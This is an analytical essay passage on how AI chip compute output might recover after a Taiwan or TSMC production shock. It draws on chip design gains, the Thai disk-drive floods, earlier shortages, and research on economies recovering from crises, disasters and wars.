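If the planned 4 nm process had been ready, the first Blackwell wafers would have provided four times as much 8-bit computing power as the last A100 wafers. Compute flow has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so a fourfold gain equals about 18 months of growth.

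If only the old 7 nm process had been available, Blackwell's circuits would have needed twice the area, because a Blackwell die has about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as an A100. Each wafer would still have carried about twice the computing power of an A100 wafer, which is worth nine months. The chips would probably also have run more slowly, since TSMC said its 5 nm process was about 15% faster than 7 nm at the same power. Losing that speed would cut the gain to about 1.7 times, or seven months.

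| Chips made after the restart | Computing power per wafer | Growth recovered | Share of the 54 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old design | 1 times | None | None |
| New design, old process | 1.7–2 times | 7–9 months | 13–17% |
| New design, planned process | 4 times | 18 months | 34% |

The shares in the last column also apply roughly to shorter outages. After a two-year blockade, new designs would recover about eight of the 24 lost months on the planned process and three or four on the old one. The initial flow of chips would be about 30% of trend on the planned process and 20–22% on the old one, compared with 16% if TSMC went back to the old designs. If growth then continued at its earlier rate, AI compute would remain about 16 months behind trend on the planned process and 20 or 21 on the old one.

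The eight-month estimate may be slightly too high. The example implies that computing power per wafer grew about 1.36-fold a year, but the estimate for 2025 was 1.25-fold. At that slower rate, design improvements made during a two-year outage would be worth just under six months. Some of the gain would also arrive late, because the newest designs would still need a year or more of samples, corrections and production.

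Counting Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic would double the gain per wafer, but it would not bring compute any closer to trend, because buyers would have had the same chips without an outage and the trend would have been higher too. The same applies to any other improvement designers would have made anyway. Designs held up by the outage restore the growth that better chips would have brought, but they do not replace the fabs that TSMC would have built in the meantime.

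To recover more than that, designers would have to improve chips faster than they would have without a shock. They might try, since a company that cannot get enough wafers has a strong reason to get more computing from each one. The extra time would also let them test more thoroughly and avoid some corrections.

*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) suggests the more radical approach of using AI to find new architectures and building them at 12 nm or 7 nm, where yields are high and several companies have capacity. This could matter most if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed. On the figures above, two 7 nm wafers with a modern design could provide about as much computing power as one 4 nm wafer. But much of the world's 7 nm capacity is also in Taiwan, and the older 12 nm lines elsewhere would need many more wafers to match that power. Each chip would also need HBM and advanced packaging,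 so twice as many small, slow chips could use far more of both.

### Evidence to look for

Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will be a useful test of how much chips can still improve through design alone. Nvidia planned it for 2027 on the same 3 nm process as Rubin, with more dies in each package. If 8-bit speed *per die* rises by half or more, design alone can still deliver large gains, and the estimate of three or four months for the old process would be too low. If speed per die hardly changes, as happened with Blackwell Ultra, the estimate is probably too high.

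Tesla's AI5 could show how much a chip design loses today when it moves between fabs. Independent laboratories could measure the area, speed and power use of the Samsung and TSMC versions, as they did with the A9. Unlike a phone processor, the AI5 is built mainly for AI arithmetic, so the results would be better evidence of how a large accelerator would be affected.

The most direct test would be for Nvidia or Google to adapt a current AI chip for a Samsung or Intel fab outside Taiwan, order a few hundred samples, and record how many months and corrections it took. The trial would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and if a shock came, the company would already have a second version of the chip that had been made and shown to work.

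## Whether output returned to trend after earlier shocks

Fabs, yields, orders and designs would each recover at a different speed, and there seems to be no example of a long halt in leading-edge chipmaking that shows how quickly output would recover overall. Earlier shocks to other industries, cities and countries provide less direct evidence. Output returned to its earlier trend after some of these shocks, but after others it resumed its old growth rate from a lower level and never made up the difference.

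### Two equations for a recovery

Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of output in year $t$, so that steady growth is a straight line with slope $g$. A trend-reverting series follows

$$y_t = a + gt + u_t, \qquad u_t = \rho u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the year's shock and $\rho$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of any gap that remains a year later. A random walk with drift follows

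$$y_t = y_{t-1} + g + \varepsilon_t,$$

so each year's growth starts from wherever output stood the year before, and there is no line to go back to.

Suppose a shock opens a gap of $S$ below the old trend line. After $k$ years, the gap is $\rho^k S$ under the first equation and still $S$ under the second. The first equation therefore predicts a period of unusually fast growth, which a full catch-up requires. The second predicts that growth returns to its normal rate, leaving a fixed delay. A widening loss fits neither equation because it requires $g$ to fall.

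The size of $\rho$ matters a great deal. If the flow of compute had been tripling each year and then halted for two years, the stock would be at 11% of trend. If half the logarithmic gap then closes each year, the stock reaches 76% of trend after three years. If only a tenth closes each year, it reaches 20% after three years and 46% after ten. For planning purposes, reversion that slow is hardly different from a random walk.

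Economists have the same difficulty with national output. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2020) reviews four decades of argument about it. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested long American series and could not reject a random walk, in which shocks have permanent effects. John Cochrane then compared how much growth varies over many years with how much it varies over one. Adjusted for the length of the period, this ratio is 1 for a random walk and close to 0 for a series that returns to trend. The ratio for American output was about a third, which suggests that much of a shock fades, but slowly. Timothy Cogley calculated the same ratio for nine rich countries with data from 1871 to 1985, and the average outside the United States was 1.16. By 1990 Lawrence Christiano and Martin Eichenbaum had concluded that the data were insufficient to distinguish a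 random walk from a series that returns to trend.

Large shocks with a known date are more informative than ordinary ups and downs, because the gap they open is easier to see.

### Disk drives after the Thai floods

The closest industrial case is the flooding of Thailand's disk-drive factories in October 2011. Like AI chips, disk drives came largely from a few places and had been falling exponentially in price per unit of storage, in their case for about 30 years, according to MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014). Estimates of the flooded area's share of world production capacity range from a quarter, in the online essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, to 40%, in a 2017 post on digital-storage specialist David Rosenthal's DSHR's Blog.

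The flooded factories restarted quickly. Water up to 1.8 metres deep surrounded Western Digital's main plant for more than a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood*. Thai navy divers recovered manufacturing tools, which the company cleaned and reused. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December 2011, but others did not restart until March.

World hard drive shipments fell 29% in the last quarter of 2011, then rose 18% the next quarter to 145 million, according to figures from the research firm IHS iSuppli in CDRinfo's *Hard Disk Drive Prices Not Expected to Return to Pre-Flood Levels* (2012). That was about 84% of their level before the flood. *Slowing Moore's Law* finds that volume had recovered by September 2012, eleven months after the flood. Tom's Hardware's *Hard Drive Shipments Back on Record Track After Thai Floods* reported that IHS expected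 shipments of drives for computers to reach a record 524 million in 2012, up from 502.5 million in 2011.

Prices took longer to recover. The average price of a drive rose from $51 to $66 within a quarter. The online backup company Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not get that price again until September 2013. Analysts had guessed that the market would recover in three months to a year. Backblaze spent $2.31 million on drives over those two years and calculated that it would have spent $1.78 million if prices had kept falling at the old rate. It limited the difference by changing manufacturers and by buying external drives in shops and removing them from their cases.

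Hard drive prices should have fallen over those two years but had only returned to their pre-flood level, which left them two years behind trend. Companies and reporters described this as a return to normal, as in Tom's Hardware's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices*.

*Slowing Moore's Law* tested whether prices would then catch up. It argues that manufacturers get cheaper and better largely by producing more. If research had continued through the shortage anyway, as someone who doubted this might expect, it would have left a backlog of improvements, and prices would have fallen faster than before for a while. There was no sign of this by August 2012. The essay then made four price forecasts, all of which proved too optimistic, assuming that prices would go back to halving every year from their new, higher level, which would have been a fixed delay.

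| Date | Forecast, gigabytes per dollar | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

*Cheapest drives on sale at one online shop.*

Halving every year is faster than the usual fall in price per gigabyte, which Rosenthal puts at 30–40% a year. But even a 30% annual fall from August 2012 would have given buyers about 41 gigabytes per dollar two years later, and they got 33. One drive bought in March 2011 had already provided 29 gigabytes per dollar, so buyers had gained little in three years.

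### How much of the slowdown the floods caused

These results look like a widening loss, but the floods may not have caused most of it. Rosenthal had graphed disk prices with Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz. By 2014 prices were more than seven times as high as the old trend implied, but they had begun to leave that trend in 2010, a year before the floods.

Data on disk technology support his view. Disk makers mainly cut the price of a gigabyte by fitting more data onto each square inch. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, uses IBM data to show that this density grew only 14% a year between 2008 and 2016 and was slowing further, while the density of flash memory grew 33% a year with no sign of slowing. If a disk of a given size costs the same to make, 14% more data per square inch cuts the price of a gigabyte by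 about 12%. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* shows a similar fall in the company's prices, from 4.4 cents a gigabyte in September 2013 to 1.44 cents in November 2022, or about 11% a year.

How far behind the floods left the industry therefore depends on how fast prices would have fallen without them.

| Assumed yearly fall in price without the floods | Delay in September 2013 | Delay in November 2022 |
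|---|---|---|
| 26% (Backblaze's experience, 2009–2011) | 2 years | 7.5 years |
| 20% (the industry's own forecast) | 2 years | 6.2 years |
| 12% (from the growth in density) | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| 10% (Rosenthal's cautious projection) | 2 years | 0.6 years |

*Calculated from Backblaze's prices, starting from 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011.*

The same prices are thus consistent with a widening loss, a fixed delay or a slow but nearly full catch-up. The 12% row is probably closest to the truth because it has a physical basis, and it gives a fixed delay of a little over two years. But it relies on one company's purchases and on a density figure that includes the flood years. The result for 2013 is much firmer, since none of the price data showed a burst of improvement in the two years after the factories reopened.

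Mergers are another possible cause. In 2011 and 2012 three deals cut the number of drive makers from five to three, which could have weakened competition just as the factories were recovering. In *Mergers and innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021) estimated what each company would have done without the deals. They found that research spending rose after the deals and patents fell, but they think the companies mostly stopped filing duplicate and defensive patents. Seagate and Toshiba brought out more new models. Western Digital brought out fewer, which may be because competition authorities had made it run its new Hitachi business separately for years. Bennato and colleagues also cite an industry simulation in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020), which they say suggests that mergers do little harm to innovation as long as three companies remain.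 Weaker innovation therefore does not seem to be the cause, though the three remaining companies could still have kept prices high.

Demand was also falling. Sales of personal computers and their disks peaked in 2010, and drive shipments then declined by 9% a year as flash memory spread, according to StorageNewsletter. IHS's forecast of 575 million drives for computers in 2016 now looks much too high. Total capacity shipped each year is the closest disk equivalent of compute flow, since it reflects both the number of drives and their size. By 2016 the capacity shipped on all storage media was growing by a steady 77 exabytes a year rather than exponentially, DSHR's Blog (2016) reported. Few companies would build extra factories to return such a market to its old trend. AI companies in 2026 have much more reason to, so the disk case probably understates how hard chipmakers would try.

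In another respect, the comparison with hard disks makes recovery look too easy. Divers in Thailand could salvage the flooded production tools, but an EUV machine would be unlikely to work after being submerged in two metres of water.

### Two shortages that ended in a glut

In July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan stopped production of most of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used to package chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes press reports that the spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte within four weeks. Engineers found other resins within about a week, but memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995. Because prices stayed flat, the essay concludes that the explosion may have had lasting effects, although a specialist it quotes attributes the length of the shortage to other causes.

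But by about 1998, memory prices were at or below their pre-1993 trend. High prices had led memory makers to build new fabs, which opened at around the same time, and in 1996 prices fell by around three-quarters.

Solar panel prices also returned to trend after a shortage of purified silicon held them roughly flat between about 2004 and 2008, following decades of decline. Silicon makers expanded, and within a few years of the shortage ending, prices had fallen to the level predicted by the earlier relationship between price and cumulative output.

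In both industries production continued, so engineers kept learning and companies kept earning money. Both also had many competing suppliers who could expand at once. The chip industry would have neither advantage, at least during a Taiwan shock. But both cases show that the price of a fast-improving product can return to trend when a shortage attracts enough investment, even though disk drives alone might suggest that it can't.

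### Countries that did not make up the loss

The broadest evidence for lasting loss comes from national economies. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) studied 190 countries from 1960 to 2001. It related each country's growth in a given year to its growth in the previous four years and to whether a crisis had begun in that year or any of the previous four. Adding up the estimated effects on growth year by year gives the gap between the level of output and where it would have been without the crisis. If economies returned to trend, later gains would offset the early losses and the total would return to zero.

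Output did not return to trend after earlier shocks. It stayed about 5% lower after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10% lower after a banking crisis and 15% lower when both happened together. Some political crises also left lasting losses, though output partly rebounded after civil wars.

Their 2017 study extended the result to ordinary recessions. It covered 192 countries, and *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena 2018), which summarizes the updated work, gives the period as 1974 to 2012. Recessions of every kind left permanent losses, including those that began with a shock abroad or a small policy mistake. Afterwards growth returned to its long-term rate without a faster phase to recover the lost output, as in the random walk.

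Other studies in the survey by Cerra and colleagues also found long-lasting losses. Laurence Ball compared 23 countries' potential output after the 2008 financial crisis with the path forecasters had expected in 2007, and found an average loss of 8.4%. In the countries hit hardest, potential output was also growing more slowly, so the gap was still widening. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff looked at 100 banking crises and found that income per head took an average of eight years just to regain its pre-crisis level.

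The survey gives several reasons why a temporary shock might do permanent harm. Companies that sell less also spend less on research, idle workers do not learn by doing, and young people who start out unemployed miss years of experience. Little of the cross-country evidence shows output ending up above the old trend, as some economists have argued it would because recessions free workers for research and drive out weak firms.

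Natural disasters give a cleaner test of whether output returns to trend. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) reconstructs the winds of about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008 to calculate each country's exposure each year. It then compares a country's growth after years of high exposure with its growth after years of low exposure.

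The data fitted only one of four possible outcomes, in which a country hit by a cyclone became permanently poorer. They did not fit a return to the old trend, or a country ending up richer because rebuilding stimulated its economy or because it replaced old equipment with better. Growth was slightly lower for about 15 years, and the small yearly losses accumulated. A cyclone year among the worst tenth left income per head 7.4% lower two decades later, a loss equal to almost four years of average growth. Both rich and poor countries suffered lasting losses.

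### Selection and reverse causation

A financial crisis might coincide with the start of a permanent slowdown without causing it. Banks often fail because borrowers learn that future incomes will be lower than they expected. In that case, output would have fallen below its old trend even if no bank had failed. Cerra and Saxena found that their results for financial crises held up when they relaxed the assumption that crises come from outside the economy, but no statistical adjustment can fully rule out this possibility.

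Central banks have often raised interest rates to bring inflation down, knowing that output would suffer. The resulting recessions help to separate the two explanations because the banks were not responding to bad news about long-term productivity. Olivier Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Lawrence Summers found that about 63% of these recessions were followed by lower output than the earlier trend implied, close to the two-thirds they found for recessions in general. This is good evidence that temporary shocks can do lasting harm, but it is not conclusive. Central banks often fought inflation just after oil prices had jumped, and expensive oil could have permanently lowered output by itself.

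The measured shortfall also depends on the choice of trend. If an economy was booming before a crisis, a line drawn through the boom years will be too steep, and output will seem to fall short of it forever. Cerra and Saxena report that countries do not usually boom before crises and recessions. But growth in rich countries has slowed gradually since the early 1970s, so anyone who extends an old growth rate for long enough will find a shortfall, with or without a recession, just as with disk drives.

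The first objection does not apply to cyclones, since bad economic prospects do not cause storms. But Eduardo Cavallo, Sebastian Galiani, Ilan Noy and Juan Pantano reached a different answer from Hsiang and Jina. They compared countries hit by very large disasters with weighted combinations of similar countries that were not hit, and found lasting losses only where a political revolution followed, as in Iran and Nicaragua in 1979. Both answers could be right, because the method Cavallo and his colleagues used can detect only large effects in a small number of cases, while Hsiang and Jina looked for small effects in thousands of storms.

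### Cities and countries that rebuilt

The best-known evidence for recovery comes from Japan. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed nearly half the buildings in them. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) examines whether the worst-hit cities stayed smaller afterwards.

Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 114 Japanese cities between 1940 and 1947 with their growth between 1947 and 1960. They used the numbers of deaths and destroyed buildings to separate the effect of the bombing from other reasons cities shrank. If city sizes followed a random walk, wartime losses would not predict later growth, and the coefficient linking the two would be 0. If cities fully regained their places, it would be −1. The estimate was close to −1, which means the typical city returned to its old size relative to other Japanese cities within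 about 15 years. Even Hiroshima returned to its prewar path, though not until around 1975. In a later paper, Davis and Weinstein found that cities also recovered the industries they had specialised in.

Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, in *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (2011), compared 584 Vietnamese districts and found much the same after the heaviest bombing in history. The most heavily bombed districts might have differed from the others before the bombing, so they also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the old border between North and South, which strongly influenced where bombs fell. They found no lasting effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002.

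Both studies compare places within one country, so they cannot detect effects the war had on the whole country. If every district in Vietnam had ended up 20% poorer than it would have been without the war, Miguel and Roland would still have found no difference between districts, as they acknowledge.

Whole countries also recovered. Organski and Kugler's *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977) projected national output from the years before each world war and found that defeated countries returned to the projected path in roughly 15 to 20 years. Angus Maddison's historical estimates show a similar pattern for the two most famous cases.

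| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Prewar growth in output per head | 1.3% a year, 1913–38 | 2.7% a year, 1913–40 |
| Lowest point | 1946, 44% of 1938 | 1945, 47% of 1940 |
| Back on the extended prewar trend | Around 1957 | Around 1964 |
| Position against that trend in 1973 | About 50% above | About 60% above |

*Calculated from Maddison's estimates of output per head.*

Output in both countries had fallen well over half below trend, a far larger gap than any banking crisis leaves, but it returned to trend and then rose far above it. Besides repairing damage, both countries were adopting technology and management methods that American companies had developed in the meantime. Germany also had less to rebuild than the damage to its cities suggests. By most estimates, West German industry had more machinery and buildings in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the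 bombing losses. Output had collapsed mainly because transport, fuel supplies and the currency had stopped working. Once these were restored, the factories could run again, much as TSMC's could after a blockade.

### Output after the pandemic

The pandemic of 2020 destroyed almost no factories, and governments spent heavily to keep companies and households solvent. In October 2023 the International Monetary Fund estimated that world output was still 3.4% below its pre-pandemic projection. Output was about 2% below projection in the euro area and about 4% below in China, but above projection in the United States.

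The differences between countries were larger in later figures. American output fell sharply in 2020 but was back on trend by 2024, having grown about 2.4% a year since 2019, roughly its pace in the previous decade. Germany's output was about the same in 2024 as in 2019, which left it around 8% below its 2010s trend of about 1.7% growth a year. The pandemic doesn't account for all of Germany's loss, because Russia cut off most of its gas in 2022 and Chinese companies took some of its export markets. Carmakers likewise never made up most of the production they lost in the chip shortage.

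### What had survived

One popular explanation for these differences is that places recover quickly when they lose buildings and machines but keep their people, knowledge and institutions. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy explained the postwar economic miracles this way in the 1960s. He argued that the skills of the workforce set the trend, that the war had pushed output far below what those skills could support, and that growth would slow once output caught up.

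| Shock | Mainly lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Japanese cities | Buildings | Relative size regained in about 15 years |
| Bombing of Vietnam | Buildings and infrastructure | No difference between districts by 2002 |
| Germany and Japan after 1945 | Output, transport, housing, many lives | Above prewar trend by the 1960s |
| Banking crises | Credit and confidence | Lasting loss of about 10% |
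| Cyclones | Buildings and infrastructure | Lasting loss in one large study |
| Thai floods | Machines and stock | Volume back within a year, prices two years late |

Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) provides the most direct test by comparing two shocks to the same science departments in German universities. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from 1933, and Allied bombs later destroyed many of the buildings. Losing a tenth of a department's scientists reduced its research output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings. The damage from bombing then disappeared, while the damage from the dismissals was still visible decades later. This comparison is more informative than one between, say, Japanese cities and Argentine banks, because the same kind of institution suffered both losses.

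Banking crises also fit the idea in part. They leave every factory standing and damage the institutions that decide who can invest.

But cyclones and the Kobe earthquake do not fit this pattern. The earthquake wrecked the Japanese city's port, then the sixth-busiest container port in the world, in January 1995. Kobe kept nearly all its workers and engineers, had one of the world's most capable governments, and rebuilt the port in about two years. By then shipping lines had moved much of their transfer traffic to Busan in South Korea and other ports, and many never came back. Kobe had fallen to seventeenth place by 1997. William duPont and Ilan Noy estimated that income per head in the surrounding prefecture was still more than a tenth lower in 2008 than it would have been without the earthquake.

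Kobe's customers could take their business elsewhere, whereas most of Hiroshima's residents wanted to return, and German factories had little competition for years after 1945. So a quick recovery seems to nearly require that people and knowledge survive, but it also needs customers and someone willing to pay for the rebuilding. For compute, customers moving to Samsung or Intel would be a loss to Taiwan but not to the world, provided those companies had the capacity to serve them.

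The historical evidence is most favorable to a return to trend in the blocked case and least favorable in the destroyed case, particularly if TSMC's engineers could not leave Taiwan. But a financial crisis after a blockade could turn a short interruption into a lasting loss of output, even if every fab and engineer remained in place.

### From national output to AI chips

National output grows by 2% or 3% a year, while the flow of AI compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year. A 10% loss sets an economy growing 3% a year back by about three and a half years, but it sets compute back by only about six weeks. A two-year halt would leave the compute stock 84% below trend, whereas even Germany and Japan bottomed out at a little under half their prewar output. No study of countries includes a gap that large, so neither the percentages nor the number of years can be applied to compute. The direction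 of the result and the reasons for it may still apply.

One reason to expect a better outcome is that the AI industry is small relative to the economy around it. To grow faster, a country has to find most of the labour and capital at home, whereas chipmakers can draw both from the rest of the world economy, as memory and solar companies did when prices were high. Leading-edge fabs may even recover as German factories did if the main obstacle is blocked shipping.

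City populations are a weaker guide. A bombed city can regain its old share of the population if people choose to live there again, without any advance in technology. But the trend in chip output keeps rising, so a fab that in 2030 had only returned to its 2027 output would be making a small fraction of the chips needed to be on trend.

Germany and Japan also had help in their postwar recoveries that chipmakers might not get. While their industries lay idle, American companies kept technology on trend by improving steel mills, cars and electronics, and the two countries could then buy licences, machines and advice. In leading-edge chipmaking, most such progress happens in Taiwan. After a long outage, TSMC could buy better machines from ASML and use better designs from Nvidia, but it could learn manufacturing methods only from Samsung and Intel, which were behind it when the outage began.
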